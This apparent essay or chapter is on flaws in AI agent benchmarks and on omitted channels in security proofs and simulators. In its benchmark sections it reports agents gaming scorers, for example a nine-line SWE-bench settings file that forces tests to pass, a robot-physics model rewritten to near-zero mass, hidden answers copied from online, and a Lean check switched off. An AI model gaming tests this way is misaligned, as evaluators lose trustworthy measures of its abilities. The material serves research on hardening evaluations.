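Benchmarks for general-purpose agents have problems similar to those of the narrower kernel benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent a real software project and a description of a bug, then runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed that the model scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the official fixes in the project's version history.

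Wang and colleagues reviewed incidents like this one and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. The table's last column shows which classes involve a route to the score that the tester didn't anticipate and which involve bad rules for marking an ordinary submission.

| Class of flaw | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | A file that the agent adds to a SWE-bench project runs inside the test software | Omitted channel |
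| Answers within the agent's reach | The public code for NetArena, a test of network management, includes 5,000 questions with their answers | Omitted channel |
| Scorer runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench's scorer executes certain answers as programs | Omitted channel |
| Agent's text can instruct an AI judge | WebArena, a test of web browsing, puts the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off | Omitted channel |
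| Weak text matching | WebArena accepts some answers just because the right word or number appears somewhere in them | Scoring error |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | If MLE-bench's scorer crashes on a submission, the later steps do not count it as a failure | Scoring error |
| Scorer accepts results the agent can influence | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file in a folder where the agent can write | Omitted channel |
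| Unnecessary permissions | Part of AgentBench runs with administrator rights it does not need | Omitted channel, mostly harmful in combination |

An exploit can need one flaw of each kind, as GenProg's did, and fixing either one is then enough to stop it.

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores submissions, searches its code for the eight classes of flaw, then writes and runs an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

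BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten widely used or recent benchmarks it was tested on, which contain about 8,600 tasks in total. On nine of them, the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several quite different tests. The exploit succeeded on every task in its database section, but the overall success rate stayed below 90 percent.

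The SWE-bench exploit takes nine lines of code. Before running the tests, the harness restores the official test files in case the agent has changed them, but it leaves new files in place. The test software automatically loads any settings file with a certain name, so an agent can add a file with that name that changes every test result to "passed". The designers had anticipated that an agent might edit the tests, but not that it might add a file next to them.

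BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The count is a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because one flaw that affects every task is enough to compromise it. The most damaging exploits usually relied on a shared environment or on results the agent could influence, because such exploits work on every task without knowledge of its content. Many of the reported flaws also rest only on the auditing agent's reading of the code, which is weaker evidence than a working exploit that proves the flaw matters.

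The audit shows that a high score on these benchmarks did not by itself prove that an agent could do the tasks. It doesn't show that published scores are false, because BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and was told to find exploits, while a model taking the test is given a task and may never see the scorer.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues next gave the exploits to a second coding agent, which tried to repair each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But BenchJack found new exploits in the repaired versions, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, remained highly exploitable.

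The benchmarks that were hard to repair had flaws in their basic design, such as running the agent's code and the scorer in the same process. A patch can block one way for the agent's code to change the results, but the code still runs where the results are produced. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign.

The researchers continued the cycle of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where it had worked well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use) and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100 percent to under 10 percent on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

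This is a good result for those four benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues picked them because the first repair had worked, so it is weak evidence about the other six. Zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The same coding agent, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the repairing, so it could easily overlook the same channel in both roles. A scorer that rejected every submission would also have no exploitable tasks, so a repaired benchmark needs a separate check that correct work still passes.

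### What agents did in 456 selected runs

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined 456 runs on three benchmarks to see whether agents actually use such flaws, with three people independently reviewing each run. They found at least one attempt to exploit the scoring in 314 runs, or 69 percent.

The 456 runs were not a random sample, so this figure is not the rate at which agents cheat. Zheng and colleagues say they drew the runs from more than 31,000 public ones, but nearly all of those 31,000 came from two benchmarks that supplied only 73 of the selected runs.

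| Benchmark | Public runs | Runs selected | Selected runs with an exploit attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 23,648 | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench | 7,834 | 18 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Not given | 383 | 252 |

The other 383 came from checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3. The collection also deliberately includes exploits that people prompted agents to attempt, but gives no count of them. The 62 cases from SkillsBench and ClawsBench are about 0.2 percent of all runs on those two benchmarks. The true rate could be much higher, since nobody reviewed the other runs in the same way. The 69 percent also includes failed attempts.

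The collection is more useful for showing how exploits develop. Agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first exploit attempt came 60 percent of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76 percent. Many exploits combined several flaws. In 21 cases, an agent first gained control of something that belonged to the scorer and ended with the scorer recording a failure as a pass. GenProg's candidate had done the same when it deleted the answer files.

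In one task, an agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The scorer ran the program and checked the movements against the robot's physical model. The agent's program contained a function that rewrote this model, reducing the robot's mass almost to zero and removing the damping from its joints. Almost any movement could then pass. Sims's creatures could exploit only errors already in their simulator, but the agent's program could edit the simulator's files.

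In another task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that compared the records, while another found the hidden answers online and copied them into the required format. Both passed, and the submitted files did not show which method each agent had used.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording what happens on the computer around the agent, including which files reach the scorer and where the score comes from. Their system, BenchShield, reached a verdict in 126 of 144 test runs and was right in 121 of those (96 percent). It wrongly flagged three agents that had not cheated. A language model given only the task, the agent's own transcript and the result was right about 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It was tested on a different set of 40 runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

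### What isolation can and cannot remove

Zheng and colleagues also checked which of the recorded exploits each common security measure would have prevented. The most effective measure was running the scorer in a separate environment that received only the agent's declared submission. This would have prevented the recorded exploit in 82 to 95 percent of the affected tasks for each of four kinds of flaw: secrets the agent could see, scoring files it could change, undeclared material that reached the scorer, and scores read from a place the agent controlled. Blocking network access would have prevented only about 2 percent of the exploits it was meant to address, because most of the exploits used files already on the machine.

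No security measure fixed scorers that treated a crash or a missing result as a success, or checks that accepted work that did not do the task. These are scoring errors, and they remain wherever the scorer runs. Distinguishing them from omitted channels is useful in practice because isolation can remove many omitted channels but cannot fix scoring errors. The percentages are probably optimistic, since an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

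Isolation also fails when the submission contains the exploit. In a Terminal-Bench 3 task, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The scorer was isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the submission included a setting that turned off Lean's final check, so an invalid proof got full marks.

BenchShield can also look for flaws before any agent runs, by tracing how information and control could flow through a task's files. On the three benchmarks, this method found 77 to 100 percent of the complete exploit routes the reviewers had identified, compared with 23 to 94 percent for BenchJack. The comparison favors BenchShield somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues turned off BenchJack's exploit-writing stage and translated its findings into their own categories.

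One of the exploits that BenchShield only partly recovered used a channel that appeared in none of the task's files. The channel belonged to the platform that ran the agent's environment, and the agent used it to place an answer in a folder where it had no permission to write. The scorer rejected the answer, so the agent gained nothing. But the task's developers could not have found the channel by reviewing their own work, and every benchmark on the same platform with the same settings had it too.

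## Security proofs and the channels they omit

If an audit finds no exploit in a benchmark, there may be none, or the auditor may not have searched hard enough. A correct security proof rules out the second explanation by showing that no strategy its model permits can break the system, including strategies nobody has thought of. This result applies to the real system if the model permits everything the real system can do. If somebody breaks the system anyway, either the attack used something the model left out or the researchers proved a weaker property than users needed.

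### Secrets in the running time

RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods, both calculate

*R* = *y*^*x* mod *n*

Here *x* is the secret key, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Cryptographers believe that working out *x* from the public values is impractical when the numbers are large enough. Nobody has proved this, but the case for these methods has been well tested. It assumes that an attacker sees only the calculation's inputs and outputs.

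Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who knows the inputs to the calculation and can time it may recover the whole key. A simple program for this calculation works through the binary digits of the secret exponent *x* and does an extra multiplication for each 1. The time a multiplication takes also depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. The attacker can therefore predict which inputs would run slowly if a particular digit were 1, and compare the prediction with the actual times to infer the digit.

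The leak does so much damage because the attacker can work out the key's digits a few at a time. A key of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The program Kocher tested handled the digits in 128 pairs, with four possibilities for each pair, so an attacker who checks one pair at a time has only 512 possibilities to check. A calculation took about 420 milliseconds on a PC of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.235 milliseconds, less than 0.06 percent. Even so, 250 timings were enough to tell a right guess from a wrong one in 88 percent of trials. An attacker can also detect an earlier wrong guess, because later guesses stop matching the measured times.

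Security researchers already knew that timing could leak information, but Kocher writes that intuition suggested only a little would escape, such as the number of 1s in the key. They had left this channel out because it looked harmless.

One defense against timing attacks is to make every calculation take the same time, but compilers, memory caches and the processor's instructions introduce variation. Random delays only slow the attack, because the number of timings needed grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack on a system whose times vary by 10 milliseconds takes 1,000 timings. Random delays that vary by a second raise this to (1,000/10)² × 1,000, or 10 million, which cryptographers would not usually consider a safe margin.

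Kocher preferred a method called blinding. The program multiplies *y* by a secret random number *v* before the calculation and multiplies the result by a second number *u* afterward, chosen so that *v*^*x* × *u* = 1 mod *n*. The extra factors then cancel:

(*y* × *v*)^*x* × *u* = *y*^*x* × *v*^*x* × *u* = *y*^*x* mod *n*

Blinding leaves the result the same, but the attacker no longer knows which number the program is working on and can't predict its timing. Kocher added that blinding "does not provably prevent timing attacks", because a maliciously designed program could still have running times that reveal the key.

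### Instructions that the processor takes back

A processor's manual describes how each instruction changes the values in registers and memory. Programmers and researchers who prove things about programs rely on this description. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early, a technique called speculative execution. After a wrong prediction, the processor discards the results and restores the earlier values, so the mistake leaves no change in the values the manual describes.

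*SoK* (2021), a survey of software defenses, explains that the discarded instructions can still change the data cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and that the processor doesn't undo those changes. Reading data from the cache is faster than fetching it from main memory, so a program can learn what the cache contains by timing its own reads.

Suppose a program checks that a position is below 16 before it reads from a list of 16 items. Someone could correctly prove from the processor's manual that the program never reads past the end of the list. But if the processor guesses that the check will pass, it may briefly read position 1,000, where another part of the program keeps a password. If the next instruction uses that value to choose a memory address, the cache will contain evidence of the password.

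*Spectre Attacks* (2018) demonstrated the effect on real processors. It describes two programs written for the demonstration, a victim containing secrets and an attacker that could read the victim's entire memory by exploiting speculative execution. It also showed that JavaScript, which web pages run, could get around the browser sandbox meant to keep pages away from other data.

The manual correctly described the values that completed instructions leave in registers and memory, but it omitted the instructions that a processor starts and then discards, and their effect on the cache. A longer search for attacks within that description would have found nothing, because the forbidden read never happens in it.

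### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

The third break was in WPA2, a security protocol that protects Wi-Fi traffic, and involved neither physics nor a hidden feature of a chip. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake. Each device combines a shared secret, such as the Wi-Fi password, with two fresh random numbers to derive a session key. The laptop then installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting data with it.

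Each encrypted message also needs a number that the device has never used with that key. WPA2 devices use a counter, which starts at zero when they install the key and goes up by one with each message. Roughly speaking, the device turns the key and the counter into a stream of random-looking digits and adds the stream to the message. If it uses the same stream twice, anyone who intercepts both encrypted messages can subtract one from the other:

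(message 1 + stream) − (message 2 + stream) = message 1 − message 2

The stream cancels out. If the attacker knows or can guess one message, the other follows.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) recounts how researchers published proof sketches for the core of the handshake in 2005 and judged it secure, and how Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 in 2017 without guessing the password. The access point routinely resends its previous message if the laptop's final confirmation doesn't arrive. Their attack exploited this by blocking the confirmation from a position between the two devices. When the laptop receives the repeated message, it installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero.

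The handshake proofs covered the secrecy of the session key and whether each side was really talking to the other. The attack left those properties intact because the attacker did not have to learn the key from the handshake. The proofs omitted the installation of the key and its effect on the counter, and the privacy of the traffic depended on both. The published standard described all of this behavior, so anyone who read the right passages together, out of more than 3,000 pages, could have found the missing channel.

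### Adding the missing behavior

Verification researchers usually respond to a break like this by stating the assumption that failed, adding the missing behavior to the model, and proving the system secure again. Patching alone may not be enough, as the history of WPA2 shows. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested a fix in 2017, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found new versions of the attack that got around both.

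Cremers and colleagues then spent about 12 person-months building a much more detailed model. It includes key installation, repeated messages, a power-saving mode that the 2018 attacks had exploited, and an attacker who controls the whole network. Under one new rule, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value learns the key. The real consequences are usually milder, so a proof that holds under this rule covers them too.

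The researchers first checked that the model without the fixes contained the known attacks. They then proved that, with certain fixes in place, the session and group keys stay secret and the handshake correctly identifies both sides. The group key protects messages that the access point sends to all devices at once. The proof rules out every attack the new model can represent, including variants nobody has described, so it establishes much more than a test showing that the published attacks no longer work.

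The new proof also relies on assumptions, which Cremers and colleagues list. For example, it assumes that one connection can't carry out the four-way handshake and a separate group-key handshake at the same time, and that each device sends its messages in the order it queued them. They did not analyze repeated installation of group keys on the receiving side. An attack could still exploit any of these gaps, but readers of the paper can see where to look for one.

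For timing, researchers extended the model by adding a record of what each instruction reveals. In a common leakage model, an attacker learns which instructions the program executes and which memory addresses it uses, but not the values stored there. Write leak(*p*, *s*) for this record when a program runs with public input *p* and secret *s*. The program is "constant-time" if, for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′,

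leak(*p*, *s*) = leak(*p*, *s*′)

A program that does an extra multiplication whenever a key digit is 1 fails this test, because different keys produce different sequences of instructions. A program that always does the same steps can pass, and a researcher can prove that it does.

Spectre then exposed a gap in the extended model, which usually recorded leakage only from instructions that a program properly executes, not from those the processor starts and discards. A program could therefore meet the definition and still leak its secret on a real chip. *SoK* discusses high-assurance cryptography, which depends on such proofs, as one of two areas where Spectre undermines security. Researchers had drawn the right lesson from timing attacks, but it protected them only against the kind of leak they had modeled.

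### Contracts for leaky processors

A proof about a program can't establish what the processor leaks, because manufacturers keep much of a chip's design confidential. A leakage contract addresses this by specifying everything a processor may reveal while it runs a program. Programmers must then keep secrets out of the information the contract lists, and the processor must reveal nothing else.

Let contract(*P*, *a*) be what the contract allows an attacker to learn when program *P* runs on input *a*, and let hardware(*P*, *a*) be what an attacker can actually measure. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of inputs *a* and *b*:

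if contract(*P*, *a*) = contract(*P*, *b*), then hardware(*P*, *a*) = hardware(*P*, *b*)

In the example of the 16-item list, let *a* and *b* differ only in the password stored at position 1,000. A strict contract lists only the addresses used by instructions that the processor doesn't discard, and these are the same for both inputs. If the cache ends up different, the processor has violated the contract. A looser contract also lists the addresses used by discarded instructions. These lists differ between the two inputs, so the difference in the cache doesn't violate the contract, and the programmer has to prevent the leak.

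*Revizor* (2021) tests real processors against such contracts. It generates programs, runs each one on different inputs, and looks for pairs of inputs that the contract treats as identical but the hardware does not. It found known weaknesses in Intel processors, including Spectre and the MDS and LVI families, as well as new variants. It did so without using any knowledge of the processors' internal design, and it reported no false alarms.

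Revizor's search could find leaks missing from anyone's model of the chip because the chip itself was part of the test, as Layzell's circuit board was in the evolution of the oscillators. The testers didn't have to describe how the processor guesses ahead, but they still had to decide what to measure. Revizor compares traces left in the cache, so a processor that leaked the same secret only through its power consumption would pass. Finding no violation is also weaker than a proof, since the tool tries only a sample of programs and inputs.

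AutoCAT instead searches for sequences of steps that reveal which memory address another program has used. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), which builds on AutoCAT, describes it as the first framework to use reinforcement learning for this. The agent can time a read from a memory location, which shows whether the data came from the cache. It can also remove an item from the cache, let the victim program run, or guess the address. Each episode ends with a guess, and the agent's success depends on whether that guess is correct.

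AutoCAT's agent doesn't need to know how the cache is built, and it can discover sequences that nobody programmed. But its designers gave it timed reads and told it whether each one was fast or slow. Suppose they had reported only the stored values, and the victim's reads changed none of them. If the victim was equally likely to have used any of four addresses, the agent would guess correctly 25 percent of the time, however long it trained. AutoCAT is good evidence that a search can find new ways to use a channel in its environment, but it is no evidence that a search could find a channel the designers had left out.

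### The limits that recent proofs state

AI agents have made software proofs much easier to produce, and some 2026 papers describe the limits of their results in unusual detail. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote the proof.

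The hardware model includes several processor cores running at once, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures. One of the main results is that if a user types a command to print "hello world" and no errors occur, the computer can't print anything else in response. The proof covers the bytes of the compiled system, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the computer will print anything, so a machine that froze on startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can rule this out by running xv6 in an emulator and seeing that it responds. They also say they have not proved that one process can't leak data to another, so a leak like the one in *Spectre Attacks* would not contradict the theorem. The proof also assumes that memory operations take effect in certain orders, so it may not apply to a chip that reorders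 them more freely.

Other teams verified software that many people already use. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes work on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes proofs for 123 open-source libraries, and *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarizes the bounds of those proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports the verification of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program on x86, the processor family in most PCs.

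| Software | What the researchers proved | Limits and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt (Ho and colleagues) | 16,700 lines of code follow the cryptographic standards and never stop with an internal error | No proof against side channels; the compiler must be correct |
| 123 libraries (EconoTimes) | 239 test programs exit without a crash or memory error | Inputs under 64 MB; a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor |
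| Signal's code (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | The machine code has key security properties of the Signal protocol | About 26,000 lines of definitions that people must trust |
| One x86 program (Leip) | Every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way | One particular processor; nothing outside interferes with the program |

Leip quotes Anthropic's own remark that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not on RISC-V. The proofs therefore apply to versions that few people use, though a bug ruled out in one version is probably less likely in the others.

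Thirty years after Kocher's paper, several of these proofs still omit side channels. SymCrypt's programmers write their code in constant-time style, but Ho and colleagues prove only that it gives the right answers. SymCrypt relies on separate tests of the compiled programs to look for known leaks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) covers security software written by AI agents, and likewise reports that the software's constant-time behavior is supported by tests but not by proof. It adds that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each.

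A model can also be wrong about the things it includes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to fix a bug in the official RISC-V model on which they based their proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a more extreme example. An AI system had to translate the deliberately false statement "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 45. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker can't detect this kind of mistake, because the proof is valid.

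Tolmach and Klaus recommend that people review the model and the statement, and that software translate the code into the model by fixed rules. They also suggest running the model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. That can catch translation errors, but it wouldn't have revealed Kocher's timing differences, because the outputs were correct.

Leip's assumption that nothing outside interferes with the program is broad enough to cover channels nobody has identified. The theorem stays true even if such a channel exists, because its conclusion applies only when the assumption holds. Anyone who relies on the program still has to check, without help from the proof, whether the assumption holds on their own computer.

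## What a search inside a model can establish

A security proof covers every behavior in its model. Testers of robots and AI agents can rarely prove anything that general, so they search a simulator for the highest score and rely on the result holding in reality. The more a score in the simulator can differ from the score in reality, the less the result establishes about reality.

### The 2*e* bound

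A strategy is anything an optimizer can choose, such as a circuit, a policy or a plan. Write J_M(*s*) for the score of strategy *s* in the model and J_R(*s*) for its score in reality. Suppose the two differ by at most *e* for every strategy:

|J_M(*s*) − J_R(*s*)| ≤ *e*

Let *m* be the strategy that scores highest in the model and *r* the one that scores highest in reality. Three steps connect them:

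1. J_R(*m*) ≥ J_M(*m*) − *e*, because the two scores of *m* differ by at most *e*.
2. J_M(*m*) ≥ J_M(*r*), because nothing beats *m* in the model.
3. J_M(*r*) ≥ J_R(*r*) − *e*, because the two scores of *r* also differ by at most *e*.

Together they give J_R(*m*) ≥ J_R(*r*) − 2*e*, so in reality the model's best strategy scores within 2*e* of the highest possible score. If *e* is 0.5 and that strategy scores 10 in the model, it scores at least 9.5 in reality, and no strategy scores more than 10.5 there. "Best" here means highest-scoring, so the bound also limits what any exploit can gain.

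### A robot that packs boxes

Suppose a robot packs boxes into a crate on a scale, and the scale's reading is the robot's score. The simulator computes the reading as one point per box, and the crate holds ten boxes. Leaning on the real scale adds 30 points. The robot can pack zero to ten boxes and can lean or not, so it has 22 strategies.

| Strategy | Score in the simulator | Score in reality |
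|---|---|---|
| Pack ten boxes | 10 | 10 |
| Pack ten boxes and lean | 10 | 40 |
| Pack nothing and lean | 0 | 30 |
| Pack nothing | 0 | 0 |

An exhaustive search of the simulator tries all 22 strategies and finds a best score of 10. The testers then check the simulator by running ordinary packing on the real robot for every number of boxes from zero to ten. The scores match exactly, so the measured error is zero. If they put *e* = 0 into the bound, they conclude that nothing in reality scores more than 10.

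The bound is correct when *e* has its true value, 30. It then allows real scores of up to 10 + 30 = 40, which is the score for packing ten boxes and leaning. But the testers measured *e* on the strategies they had tried, while the bound requires the largest error over all strategies. To learn that *e* is 30, they would have to try leaning, which would reveal the exploit and make the bound unnecessary.

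For a robot that goes on learning from the real scale, leaning on an empty crate scores three times as much as filling it.

### The half of the error that testers can measure

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the same bound in a way that separates the two errors. Adding and subtracting the model scores splits the shortfall of the model's winner into three parts:

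J_R(*r*) − J_R(*m*) = [J_R(*r*) − J_M(*r*)] + [J_M(*r*) − J_M(*m*)] + [J_M(*m*) − J_R(*m*)]

The middle part is never positive, because *m* is the best strategy in the model. The last part is the amount by which the simulator overrates its own winner. Testers can measure it by running the winner in reality. (Selection tends to make this part positive, as in the simulation optimization bias.)

The first part is how much the simulator underrates the strategy that works best in reality, and it includes the error from an omitted channel. Testers can't measure this part directly because they don't know which strategy is best. For the packing robot, the three parts are 30, 0 and 0. Testing the winner would show perfect agreement between the simulator and reality, even though the simulator is wrong by 30 points about a strategy the testers never ran.

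Testers can extend their measurements to untried strategies if they assume that similar strategies have similar scores. Suppose that neither J_M nor J_R changes by more than *L* per centimeter of difference in how the arm moves, and that every possible movement is within *d* centimeters of one they have tested. Then

*e* ≤ largest error in the tests + 2*Ld*

With *L* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, a measured error of zero guarantees that *e* is at most 1. This would solve the problem if the assumption held, and it roughly does for many inaccuracies in friction or mass. It fails for leaning, because an arm one millimeter above the scale adds nothing to the reading, while an arm pressing down on it adds 30. Software is even less smooth, because changing one character in a file name can determine whether a program overwrites its own tests.

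### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the bound, the simulation lemma, which starts from errors in single steps rather than in whole strategies. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which the expected reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. If two such processes have the same states, and their rewards and transition probabilities are close for every state and action, then any policy earns nearly the same total reward in both.

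Lobel and Parr state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1. A discount factor *γ* below 1 gives later rewards less weight, so the largest possible total is 1/(1 − *γ*). Let *ε*_R be the largest error in the expected reward at any state. For *ε*_T, add up the errors in the probabilities of all the next states, and take the largest such sum at any state. With V for a policy's total reward in one process and V̂ for its total in the other, the lemma is:

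|V − V̂| ≤ *ε*_R/(1 − *γ*) + *γε*_T/(2(1 − *γ*)²)

The square in the last term makes small errors expensive over long tasks. Lobel and Parr show that the formula exaggerates the damage, because it lets a model keep losing probability after it has none left to lose. Their replacement is:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − (1 − *ε*_R)/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*_T/2))

The table uses a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the largest possible total 100, and assumes no error in the rewards.

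| Probability the model puts on wrong next states at each step (*ε*_T/2) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

Nobody can tighten the bound in the last column without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of processes that differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of entering a state where it receives no reward and cannot leave. If that chance is 1 percent per step, the agent loses half its total reward. A policy trained in the wrong process can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, for the same reason as before. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training simulators differently,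 since better mathematics cannot shrink the gap.

Leaning violates the lemma's condition on rewards. Dividing the packing robot's scores by 40 puts them between 0 and 1. When the robot leans on a full crate, the reward is 0.25 in the simulator and 1 in reality, so *ε*_R is at least 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is at least 75 out of 100. Doubling it gives 150, which is more than any policy can lose, so the lemma is still true but no longer rules out any possible loss.

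The condition that both processes have the same states can also fail. Suppose leaning also bends a spring, so that the scale reads 30 too high from then on. The simulator has a single state for "ten boxes in the crate, arm raised", but the real reward there is 10 or 40, depending on whether the robot has leaned before. The simulator needs a variable for the spring before the accuracy of its reward is well defined.

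Kearns and Singh's learning algorithm meets the condition by trying actions. In a state it does not know well, it takes the action it has tried least often there, and it counts the state as known only after many visits. If leaning is one of its available actions, the algorithm will try it. The number of visits their formula requires at each state grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the visits needed at each one by 16.

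A simulator learned from recordings is limited by what they contain. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a second simulation lemma for this case. Its bound has one term for the model's error and another for the difference between the tested policy and the policy that collected the data. If all the recordings come from ordinary packing, the second term is large for any policy that leans, even if the model fits the recordings well.

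### When a missing variable changes

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when data from deployment eventually corrects a simulator. The paper's simulator matches the historical data exactly, but it averages over a variable that it doesn't represent, such as customer demand, and that variable then shifts.

Parikh and colleagues give the example of a retailer who calculates each store's orders with such a simulator. If a store sells out, the retailer learns that everything sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. When the shift changes only the results of actions that the current policy never takes, the data from that policy look the same as before. Updating the simulator with those data doesn't change its estimate for the untried actions, an effect they call lock-in.

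The loss can grow with the square of time, because the shift keeps growing. Suppose an untried action improves by 0.01 points a day relative to the current one. A policy that never tries it loses about 50 points over 100 days and about 200 points over 200 days.

Detecting the change requires taking the untried action, which leads to a loss if nothing has changed and the action is worse. Parikh and colleagues prove that detection can't avoid that loss in this case. Their retailer is also better off than most testers, because the simulator already includes larger orders as an option and is wrong only about how well they would do.

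However, data about ordinary behavior can reveal an exploit that nobody has tried if the model describes the right mechanism. Parikh and colleagues note that an analyst with a structural model of demand, one that describes how customers respond to stock, can work out the effect of orders that no store has placed. The same applies to the packing robot. If the simulator had treated the scale as a device that measures downward force, ordinary packing would have shown that each box's weight adds one point, and it would have followed that pressing down with the weight of 30 boxes adds 30. A simulator that counts boxes fits the same data equally well but would not predict this exploit.

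### Proofs and over-approximation

Proofs replace the condition of small error with a condition about which behaviors the model contains. As before, let M be everything that can happen in the model and R everything that can happen in reality, and let B be the set of behaviors that nobody wants. A model over-approximates reality if R lies entirely inside M. The argument is then short:

1. Every real behavior is in M.
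2. No behavior in M is in B.
3. So no real behavior is in B.

An omitted channel makes the first line false, as happened in the broken security proofs. Simulator artifacts do little harm here because they can't make an unsafe system look safe, though they can cause a false alarm in line 2.

The claim that the scale's reading always equals the number of boxes holds for all 22 strategies in the simulator, and checking all of them amounts to a proof. In reality, a robot that leans on a full crate produces a reading of 40 with ten boxes, which is not in M. To get an over-approximating model, the testers could let the scale show any number its display can show, say from 0 to 50. The claim is then false in the model, as it is in reality. A search for the highest score in this model returns 50, which no real strategy reaches but which is a correct upper limit on the real score, unlike the earlier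 result of 10.

Software analysts routinely use such upper bounds. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, explain that a program's call graph, which shows which functions can call which others, gives an upper bound on the code that testing can reach. The graph may include calls that never happen when the program runs. No method can remove all of these calls for every program, since one that always gave the exact answer would also solve the problem of verifying software.

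The argument also works only for claims about every behavior. If an over-approximating model contains a strategy that packs twelve boxes, a real robot may still be unable to carry it out.

### Estimating what testing has not yet found

When neither condition can be met, testers can still ask how likely the next trial is to show something new. The mathematician I. J. Good published an answer in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited much of it to Alan Turing. Good's setting is a random sample of animals of various species, and the method needs almost no assumptions about how common each species is:

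chance that the next trial shows a new behavior ≈ behaviors seen exactly once / number of trials

To see why, we can set one trial aside and look for its behavior in the others. It will be missing only if it occurred exactly once. The number on the right is therefore exactly the fraction of trials whose behavior appears in no other trial.

Suppose the packing robot makes 1,000 runs. In 900 it packs normally, in 60 it drops a box, in 35 it turns a box twice, and in each of the remaining 5 it does something it does in no other run. The estimated chance that the next run shows something new is 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent.

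In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Here a "species" is a path through the program's code. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred only once, which gives an estimate of 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

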